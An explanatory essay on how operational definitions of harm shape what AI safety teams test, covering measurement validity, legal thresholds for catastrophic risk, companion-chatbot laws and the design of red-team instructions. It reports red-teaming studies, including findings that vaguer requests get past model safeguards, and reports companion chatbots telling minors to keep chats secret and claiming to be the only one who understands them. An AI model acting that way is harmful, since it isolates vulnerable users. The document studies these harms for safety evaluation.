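# How the Operational Definition of Harm Shapes What AI Safety Teams Measure and Optimize

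## What it means to define harm operationally

An operational definition of harm is one precise enough for a person or a program to decide whether a given case counts. The companies that build AI chatbots need one, as do the academic groups and government institutes that test them, because nobody can check a system for harm in general. Someone first has to specify, for example, that working instructions for a nerve agent count and a tasteless joke does not. Testers can then collect the system's answers, mark those that meet the definition and report a percentage, which informs decisions about what to fix and whether to release the system.

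The vocabulary for defining harm operationally comes from the social sciences. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued for bringing it into computing. The paper distinguishes a construct, which is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, which is the procedure for producing a number for it from things people can observe. Its simplest example of a construct is socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income as a stand-in, which assumes both that status equals income and that the recorded income is correct. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, this measure would understate the status of an artist with a large fortune and small earnings, even if the earnings were recorded accurately.

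Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, apply the distinction between a construct and its operationalization to red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully to find its faults. Harmfulness is the construct, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges to have produced harm, is one operationalization of it. Papers often don't state how the two connect, and 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed don't define harm.

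Turning a loose idea of harm into a number requires several choices, which *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) sets out in order, using the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers start with a "background concept", which covers every group and every sense of the word "demean". They narrow this to an explicit definition by picking certain groups and certain observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Then they build instruments, such as guidelines for human annotators or a trained classifier, to produce the measurements. Each narrowing leaves something out. Picking some groups gives others lower priority. A colleague might notice that the patterns do not include common slurs, and disabled people might object that the patterns leave out being called "inspirational".

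According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go from a loose idea to a measurement instrument without writing an explicit definition first. Two well-known tests for stereotyping relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition, so each worker used their own understanding of what a stereotype is. Skipping the explicit definition also gives people such as parents and patient groups little chance to object, because they can dispute a sentence in a policy much more easily than a trained classifier.

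### Too narrow, too broad

A measure can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or it can pick up something else. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick uses the educational testing terms "construct underrepresentation" for the first problem and "construct-irrelevant variance" for the second. A history exam written in difficult prose has the second problem because it partly measures reading, so poor readers get scores that are too low for the history they know. Messick holds that every assessment has both problems. If so, every definition of harm will have them too, and whoever writes one is choosing how much of each to accept.

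Two cases in Jacobs and Wallach show how much the choice of proxy can matter, even when the proxy looks reasonable. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This measure misses crimes that never led to an arrest and includes false arrests. The other case concerns hospital programs that offer extra help to patients with the greatest needs. Many of the models that select these patients use past healthcare costs as a proxy for need. But costs also reflect access to care, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

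It is easy to define harm too narrowly or too broadly. A definition limited to illegal content leaves out lawful responses that injure people. A rule that counts every answer about drug doses as harmful includes answers to a nurse checking a prescription. Training a model on such a rule will cause over-refusal, where the model declines legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Coverage is the share of real harms that fall under some category of the list in use, and it limits everything built on that list. Suppose a safety classifier, a model that flags text in the listed categories, catches a share r of the harms those categories cover, and the categories cover a share c of all real harms. If it flags nothing outside them, it catches c × r of the total. With c = 0.5 and r = 0.95, that is 47.5%. A great deal of engineering might raise r to 0.99, but the total would rise only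 to 49.5%. A team that looks only at r will believe it has nearly finished. Labeled examples make r fairly easy to estimate, but c is harder to estimate because no one has a complete list of real harms.

An advantage of narrow definitions is that people can apply them consistently, which social scientists call reliability. A lack of reliability is a serious problem. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A test for a particular illegal image or synthesis route will not vary that much, but it can still be a poor measure of harm.

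Better annotation guidelines cannot settle every disagreement about what counts as harm. Two teams may differ over whether loneliness is a harm or only an unhappy state because they hold different views of what a company owes its users. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about fairness, and it applies to harm with little change. They add that measures change the thing measured, as when schools began teaching to the test once teachers were scored on test results. AI developers can go further than schools did, by training a model directly to score well on the measure.

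### The stages a definition passes through

In rough order, a definition of harm moves through these stages:

1. A company or a legislature writes a policy, usually with a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories and a definition of each.
2. Whoever runs a red-teaming exercise turns some of those categories into instructions that tell people or programs what to look for.
3. Annotators, human or automated, label responses as harmful or harmless, and engineers train classifiers on the labels.
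4. Researchers assemble a benchmark, a standard set of test cases with a rule for scoring them.
5. Engineers use the labels and scores as a training target, so that the model produces less of whatever they penalize.
6. Managers set a release gate, a result that the model must reach before they deploy it.

In practice, teams borrow a classifier from one place and a benchmark from another, and inherit definitions they never discussed. Still, an omission early in the chain is hard to correct later. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can surface. Some of the instructions they read don't specify what counts as harmful, while others contain a full taxonomy with criteria for every category. Similarly, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues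 (2026) found in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that 81% of 210 safety benchmarks test only for predefined, known risks, and that 34% state which risks they leave out.

### Content harm and interaction harm

A reader can identify content harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, from a single response alone. Interaction harm arises from a pattern across many exchanges and its effect on the user, so each response may look acceptable on its own. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who talks to an AI companion every day for weeks or months, and whose decisions and emotional state change even though each reply would pass a standard safety test.

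Harmful behavior can be "compositional", when each reply is benign but the repetition does damage, or "emergent", when the behavior appears only after several turns. Most safety evaluations have sent one prompt and graded one answer, which misses both kinds. Most multi-turn tests assume a malicious user who is trying to extract something, so they are a poor model of how a lonely user behaves.

Some harms are also harder to measure because they cannot be observed in the model's output alone. A classifier can match an image to a legal category by examining only the image. But finding manipulative language in a response does not establish that it influenced anyone, and finding warmth does not establish dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that establishing these effects requires measuring the person. The effects also vary between people, since "I'm always here for you" means something different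 to a teenager with no friends than to a novelist testing dialogue.

Interaction harm can still be measured. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments with people have linked a model's behavior to an effect, testers can use that behavior as a cheap proxy in ordinary automated tests. But those experiments must come first. They are slow and expensive, and they raise ethical problems when the users at risk are children. A team with a deadline therefore has a strong incentive to define harm as something it can measure from a single response.

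### A companion chatbot and a 15-year-old

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the definition of harm. Over several weeks, a companion chatbot tells a lonely 15-year-old in six responses that it alone understands them, and in three others asks them to keep the chats secret. The chats contain nothing sexual or illegal.

| What the chatbot does | Violations if harm means illegal content or physical injury | Violations if harm also includes isolation and secrecy |
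|---|---|---|
| Claims that it alone understands the user (6 responses) | 0 | 6 |
| Asks the user to keep the chats secret (3 responses) | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 0 | 9 |

The transcript is the same in both columns. Under the narrow definition, the case would count as harm only if the teenager were later physically harmed, which would be too late for a test to help them.

The elements of the made-up case are realistic. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, working with the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 bots on the companion service Character.AI from accounts registered to children. Some bots claimed a special relationship that no one else would understand, and several told the child accounts to hide romantic and sexual relationships from their parents. The made-up case leaves out the romance and sex but keeps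 the isolation and secrecy, because a content-based definition has trouble with those.

The group's own method also relies on an operational definition of harm. The researchers counted each "single response" with harmful content as one instance and found 669 instances, about one every five minutes. They sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, so this rate doesn't estimate how often an average child would encounter harm. The count also depends on the unit. The made-up case has nine violations if scored by response and two if scored by category, while a clinician might count the whole relationship as one. And since the researchers spent little more than an hour with any one bot, their method could detect a request for secrecy but not the effects of weeks of such requests.

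Lawmakers have begun to write the wider kind of definition. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against a list of "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a user is a minor or aim the product at minors. The list includes encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults, which fits the request for secrecy exactly. It also includes outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The claim to be the only one who understands probably belongs there, though an operator could reply that nobody designed the output to isolate anyone. A wider definition creates borderline cases like this one, and also false alarms. The same line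 might count even in a story that a teenager is writing with the chatbot's help.

### The claim to test

AI safety teams tend not to search for, label, score or optimize against harms that their operational definition omits. If that is right, the made-up chatbot would pass every stage at a company with the narrow definition. The red team would not be told to test for the omitted harm, the classifier would have no label for it, and the benchmark would not count it against the chatbot's score.

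The operational definition of harm may only partly determine what safety teams measure and optimize. Red-teamers depart from their instructions, annotators apply their own sense of what is wrong, and a model trained to avoid some harms may well avoid similar ones. Some harms may also go unmeasured because they are hard to measure, and the definition may omit them for the same reason. If so, rewriting the definition would change little.

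Figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, give some support to the claim. In October 2025 the company published results on two new test sets, one for emotional reliance and one for mental health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that a grading model checks whether each response follows the relevant company policy, and a higher score is better. The August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, compared with 0.65 to 0.93 on older categories such as harassment and extremism. The updated October model scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that emotional reliance will now be part of the standard baseline safety tests.

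So the weak categories were the ones without an established test, and they improved sharply once the company began scoring them. The comparison is rough, because the test sets may differ in difficulty and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The new tests and the updated model also arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much defining the harm contributed.

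## Legal and corporate sources of narrow harm definitions

Narrow definitions of harm are older than AI. Engineers working on reactor and aircraft safety and judges deciding injury claims concentrated on physical damage. Recent AI laws and company policies mostly do the same, and some also require a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage.

### The engineering tradition

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep the risk from a whole system, such as an airliner or a nuclear plant, at an acceptable level. It became widespread in aviation and nuclear power between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in this field a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A system that sometimes hurts people can still count as safe if the risk is low enough to accept. Harm at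 first meant damage to people's bodies or to property, and later also to the environment.

*Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons for this focus. Almost everyone agrees that physical damage is bad, so regulators could avoid political arguments about it. Investigators can usually see and count it. Older systems also followed fixed rules in a single domain, which limited the kinds of harm they could do. Safety researchers studied mental strain, but mainly for its physical consequences. For example, a cluttered cockpit display mattered because an overloaded pilot might crash.

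The tradition has always covered more than physical harm, though. Fearnley and Habli's (2025) account of it in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, alongside burns and broken bones. They argue that, with AI, people now also use "safety" for milder harms to mental wellbeing and for quite different things such as systemic injustice.

Fearnley and colleagues think the physical definition is not enough for AI, because a system that talks can hurt someone without touching anything. In one of their examples, a user asked Google's Gemini about households led by grandparents, and it replied by calling the user a burden on society and asking them to die. Another example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds phone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. According to a study of Dora, clinicians may burn out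 sooner if it takes all the easy cases and leaves them only the hard ones.

They propose adding psychological harm to safety assessments and defining it as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This definition includes even frustration, which all software causes in some users, but it can still work because they separate what counts as harm from how much risk is acceptable. A chatbot could pass despite annoying thousands of people, or fail because it has a small chance of causing depression. They would leave out systemic harms, such as damage to democracy, because these develop slowly through politics and culture and testers cannot find them in a model's outputs.

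It is less clear that existing methods can handle the addition. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate theirs with a bow-tie diagram, with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add controls on each side to prevent the event or limit the damage. Their example is toxic output from a chatbot, which suits the diagram because someone can point to the offending message. But if a teenager has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, talking to it every night for six weeks and no longer seeing friends, there is no obvious event to put in the middle.

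### Emotional harm in court

U.S. courts long refused to compensate people for fright or distress alone. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), a pregnant woman miscarried after a team of horses nearly ran into her. New York's highest court rejected her claim because the horses had not touched her. The judges feared that such injuries would be easy to fake and that allowing her claim would encourage a great many others.

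Courts also worried that liability could be out of proportion to the carelessness that caused it. A collision injures a limited number of people, but it can distress everyone who sees it or hears about it. If defendants were liable for all that distress, a moment's carelessness could bankrupt them. Requiring a physical injury was a crude way to limit liability.

Courts have since relaxed the rule. New York abandoned its version in 1961, and in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968) the California Supreme Court let a mother sue after she watched a car kill her daughter, although she was in no danger herself. Someone who claims only emotional harm from negligence still usually has to show that they were in physical danger, that they saw a close relative injured, or that the defendant owed them a special duty. Emotional harm is worth much more in court when it accompanies a physical injury, since a person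 with a broken leg can also recover for the pain and fear.

The difference affects estimates of a company's legal exposure. Suppose a chatbot leaves a thousand users depressed and contributes to one death. The death could lead to a large wrongful-death award, while most of the depressed users would struggle to bring a claim. A lawyer who ranked harms by expected cost would put the death first and might leave out the depression.

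### Thresholds for catastrophe

US state laws on the most powerful AI models set a threshold for harm well above a single injury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act, whose amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

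Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI uses a policy called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide which dangerous capabilities to track and which safeguards a model needs before release.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Severe harm" |
| Harm to people | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" |
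| Economic harm | Over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | Over $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| One event? | Yes, "a single incident" | Yes, "a single incident" | Not required, but a tracked harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable" |
| How the harm arises | Expert help with mass-casualty weapons; an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; escape from control | The same | Currently biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself |

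The two state definitions are now nearly identical. Before it was amended, the RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 also required more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers in both states lowered the number but still counted only deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

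Suppose a companion chatbot makes a million users more isolated, and each loses $2,000 to therapy and missed work. The total is $2 billion, twice the figure in the state laws. Even if this money counted as lost "property", the claim would fail because the losses come from a million separate relationships instead of a single incident, and encouraging isolation is not among the listed ways for the harm to arise. OpenAI's threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, each user would have to lose $200,000 to reach it.

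Deaths can also fall outside the state definitions. If 60 users died by suicide over a year after a chatbot encouraged them, the total would exceed the threshold of 50, but each death would probably count as a separate incident. Encouraging a suicide is also not one of the listed crimes, which are murder, assault, extortion and theft. California treats it as a separate offense.

Both states also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can involve less harm. A single bodily injury is enough if it happens because someone stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or because the developer lost control of the model. If a model deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk, that can count even without an injury. None of these provisions would apply to the companion chatbot and the lonely 15-year-old, because nobody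 stole the model and it did what its developer built it to do.

OpenAI's definition leaves a little more room for psychological harm, because the company does not explain what "grave injury" means. Severe depression in several thousand people might qualify. But OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, and psychological harm fits some of them poorly. The harm must be immediate or beyond remedy, whereas dependence usually builds slowly and people can recover from it. Testers must also be able to measure capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. This requirement is consistent with the rival explanation, that definitions omit some harms because those harms are hard to measure. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion from the framework to its terms of service (Fortune, 2025).

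None of these thresholds is a complete definition of harm. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. That other work includes its test for emotional reliance. The state laws likewise operate alongside consumer protection law, ordinary injury law and newer rules for chatbots. The danger is that someone will treat everything below a threshold as safe when the threshold was meant for a different purpose.

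### Definitions that include psychological harm

Organizations that collect reports of AI failures have adopted wider definitions of harm than regulators of powerful models have. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards, published one such definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper defines an AI incident as one or more events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm: injury or harm to health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

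Their definition also addresses the million small injuries by including a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Serious harm to one person's health is enough to make an incident serious. If the 15-year-old became ill, the case would count, and if illness were only plausible, it would count as a hazard. But the OECD wrote this definition for an international reporting system, lets each country choose its own scope, and does not require companies to pass a test before releasing a chatbot.

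CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, instead divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is "observable, verifiable, and definitive", and includes injury, financial loss and property damage. Intangible harm can't be observed directly or has no material effect, such as biased treatment or a violation of privacy. Depression would presumably be intangible until it led to something visible, such as a hospital admission. The framework covers both kinds, but tangible harm is easier to detect and the data on it are more consistent, so a database built on the framework will probably miss more of the intangible harm. Someone who judged the size of each problem by the number of entries would underestimate psychological harm.

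Binding law also covers psychological harm. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which Fearnley and colleagues use as a precedent, defines harm as "physical or psychological". California's *SB 243*, signed on October 13, 2025, applies specifically to companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists its main duties. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to direct users to crisis lines, and they have additional duties toward minors.

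From July 1, 2027, operators must report every year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, according to the Daily Journal's *New safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. They must also measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, though the law does not specify which. This is an unusually direct case of a legal definition creating a measurement, since companies that had no reason to count crisis referrals will now have to. They will not have to count users who have withdrawn from their friends, so the 15-year-old would not appear in the annual figures unless suicide came up.

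An earlier version of SB 243 went further, banning reward systems that foster addictive engagement and requiring independent audits, according to a 2025 California Legislature committee analysis. A competing bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors. The state senate narrowed it to the most extreme of these behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm, before Newsom vetoed it. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that technology groups had lobbied aggressively on both bills. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media complained that lawmakers had "heavily watered down" SB 243, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

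In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that come closer to regulating dependence itself. They cover AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not design a service to replace users' social contact or make them dependent. They would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when users show extreme emotion or addiction. To comply, a company would need a working measure of dependence. SB 243 does not require one, and Washington's law on "manipulative engagement techniques" largely avoids the need for one by listing what the chatbot must not do. The company would also need to monitor users' emotions quite closely, which would clearly reduce their privacy.

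### How lawsuits move the line

Most of the prominent lawsuits over chatbots followed a death. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint described his obsession with the chatbot, growing isolation and worsening depression. Character.AI denied the allegations. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

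In a case like this, the injury is still physical, and emotional dependence is part of the explanation for it. This is a modest change in the law, but it could have a large effect on testing, because once a plaintiff can argue that isolation led to a death, a company has a financial reason to look for isolation before anyone dies. The case settled, so no jury decided whether the argument was correct.

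State attorneys general can go further, because they can sue over misleading claims to consumers without proving that any particular person was physically injured. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI in September 2025 that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effects on children and teenagers. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that these states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Some of the alleged conduct is physically dangerous, such as assisting with suicide or giving bad medical advice, but the states also accuse the chatbot of encouraging delusions, a psychological harm in itself. OpenAI has responded that its protections for young users lead the industry.

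The theory behind these suits makes a company's own definition of harm relevant in court. If a company advertises a product as safe, a judge may have to decide what an ordinary parent would take "safe" to mean, and few parents would define it by a threshold of 50 deaths. The claims in these suits are still allegations, and a court may reject them.

Legislation can also make such cases easier to bring. SB 243 lets people who suffer "injury in fact" sue and recover at least $1,000. That phrase is broader than bodily injury, though courts will have to decide how much emotional harm it covers. Another law covered in O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) prevents defendants in civil cases over AI from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

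### The influence of company lawyers

Companies publish little about how their lawyers affect definitions of harm. The best-documented case is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on May 28, 2026 to explain how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. These figures plainly come from SB 53. The statute also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's definition doesn't mention but is open-ended enough to cover.

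The company now has two definitions. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of the company's approach and explains that the framework and the newer document may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal threshold does not explain why OpenAI excluded smaller harms, because the company published its own threshold of "thousands" in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. The figure it later took from the law is much lower.

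The number of deaths in the definition fell from thousands to about 50, but this seems to have changed little in what OpenAI tests for. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Both are met when a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The top tiers match as well. In this instance, the choice of categories affected testing much more than the size of the threshold did.

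There is also some direct evidence of lawyers approving a definition. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the company's internal standards for what its chatbots could say to children.

The broader claim, that legal departments keep emotional harm out of safety definitions to limit liability, is a plausible inference from incentives. A company that tests for dependence creates records that a plaintiff could use to prove it knew about the problem. But the company may also look negligent if its competitors test and it does not. The theory also fits poorly with what OpenAI did in October 2025, when it published its August model's poor score on emotional reliance while the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide were suing the company. A legal department concerned only with limiting liability would probably have kept that score private.

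## How red-team instructions decide which harms are searched for

A company's policy on harm starts to affect testing when someone turns it into instructions for a red team. The team can't test everything, because a chatbot accepts any text and people may talk to it for months. Whoever runs the exercise has to decide who will search for harms, what they should look for, when an attempt is over and what to write down, and each of these decisions can leave a harm undetected or unrecorded.

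Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Of these, 38 relied on people and 190 were automated, usually with a language model writing the attacks. They found that instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, which match the steps of a search fairly well.

| Step | Dimensions | Range in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Expertise; incentives; synchronization | From anyone to licensed professionals; fixed pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety; one live event or separate small tasks |
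| What they look for | Domain specificity; definitions of harm; examples; instruction length; activity guidelines | From "any harmful behavior" to one named risk; from no definition to a full taxonomy; from one line to several hundred words |
| Where they look | Attack target and surface | From a chat window to direct access to systems that act on their own |
| When they stop | Resource limits | From thirty minutes to two weeks, or a fixed number of queries |
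| What they record | Evaluation; role in workflow; structural constraints | From a yes-or-no flag to a numeric score; from free-form notes to a set template |

### Who does the searching

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe one of the early large red-teaming exercises, run by the AI company Anthropic. 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get the company's models to misbehave, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. None of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey reported being under 25.

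Anthropic encouraged the workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material, and paid most of them for each set of five conversations. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect which harms the workers find. Workers who find child abuse too distressing to write about will not test for it, and being paid by the set gives workers a reason to choose requests that are quick to write. Some did reuse a single fill-in-the-blank request for insults.

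Academic red teams are narrow in a different way, in their expertise. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. All 22 had a computer science background, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, although one interviewee pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

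The interviewees also tended to test for a generic user, without asking whom a risk would affect. An adult tester can pretend to be 15, as ParentsTogether Action's researchers did on Character.AI, but someone has to think to ask for that. Only three of the 22 interviewees worked in industry, and company red teams may do better because they can afford to hire clinicians and weapons experts.

### What the searchers are told

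Anthropic's 2022 red-team instructions were deliberately loose. They asked crowdworkers to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and gave a few example topics. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. At every turn, the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, relying on their own intuitions in place of a written definition. Anthropic then used those choices to train a model that scores harmlessness, and used the scores to train its chatbots.

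This made the ratings less reliable. When three reviewers rated a sample of the attempts for success, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

Open instructions also left gaps in the search. Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the conversations by topic, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm and child abuse were less common. Workers may have stayed close to the examples in the instructions, which included stereotypes about other cultures, illegal acts and extremist views, or they may have done what most people would do when asked to make a chatbot misbehave. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, though the models had learned some Python. This omission is easier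 to explain, because the researchers acknowledge that they could have suggested the topic but held back to encourage creativity.

On the other hand, reviewers often needed the tag "Other" because the workers had found things outside the list of 20 topics. This is good evidence that people given some freedom will go beyond a taxonomy. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a taxonomy, to make sure that testers try the known harms, with open exploration to find the rest.

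Many researchers now start from someone else's list of harms. Ten of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets and their harm categories. One interviewee used OpenAI's moderation tool to filter conversations, then kept only the prompts whose responses Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as harmful. This filtering would tend to remove any harm missing from either tool's labels. The interviewee considered the resulting dataset representative because it had samples from every category in a published taxonomy, which amounts to assuming that c is 1 in the coverage formula c × r.

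Another interviewee said that most of their data concerned illegal suggestions because this was "most important and most straightforward". If they focused on illegal content because it was most important, the definition of harm guided the search, but if they did so because it was most straightforward, ease of testing guided both the definition and the search. Ease of testing is the rival explanation for why some harms go unmeasured.

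People who build datasets from scratch also leave things out. A team studying stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. One interviewee fixed 22 categories before testing began, while another collected real conversations and then sorted them into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards can reveal unexpected harms, but it depends heavily on the sorter's judgment. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues add that most taxonomies in use lack categories for risks specific to children and young people.

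Which harms red-teamers can search for also depends on what they are permitted to do. One interviewee's lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its red-teaming generated harmful content. The law also restricts what anyone may generate when testing for child sexual abuse material. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their models and received no replies.

### An experiment on the wording

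Feffer and colleagues tested how much red-team instructions matter by varying them and keeping nearly everything else fixed. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target autonomy harm, physical harm or psychological harm, at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total.

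The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them automatically. The researchers sent every attack to five openly available models, for 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
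|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: the domain only | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Medium: a subdomain | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Narrow: a subdomain and a specific harm | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Short | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Original gave examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
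| Original gave no examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Original defined harm | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Original did not define harm | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, though the evidence for definitions was the weakest (p = 0.042). More detail lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the rate fell and then rose. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes a well-guarded model refuse, while a vaguer request can get past its safeguards.

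They also found that moving from one target model to another typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31, and moving from one domain of harm to another by about 1.24. So the harm that testers look for matters nearly as much as the system they test, although an estimate from only three domains is rough. Their full statistical model explained about 10% of the variation in success, so whether a particular attack succeeds depends mostly on factors it left out.

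The three levels of detail show how a definition narrows a search. At the broad level, "autonomy harm" means losing the ability or right to make one's own decisions and control one's identity or output. One rewritten instruction asked testers to get the AI "to control the user's decisions, identity, and output", which is close to manipulation. At the medium level, autonomy harm means the loss of intellectual property, and at the narrow level it means reproducing a long passage from a particular novel. Psychological harm similarly narrows to self-harm. A reader who saw only a success rate for "autonomy harm" could easily miss that two of the three levels were about copyright.

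The attacks changed with the instructions. Under a broad instruction about psychological harm, one of the opening prompts came from a user who felt lonely and thought that no one would ever truly understand them, which closely resembles the case of the 15-year-old with the companion chatbot. The published prompts from the narrow instructions are mostly about self-injury or despair. Even the lonely prompt would probably not have led to a finding about dependence. The judge looked for a response that broke ethical, legal or safety guidelines while carrying out the task, so a warm reply claiming a special bond might well have passed.

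### Why definitions went with fewer successes

Instructions with definitions had a lower success rate, which fell from 18.7% to 15.1% overall and from 22.6% to 15.5% for psychological harm. This is a problem for anyone who wants red teams to define harm explicitly. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal.

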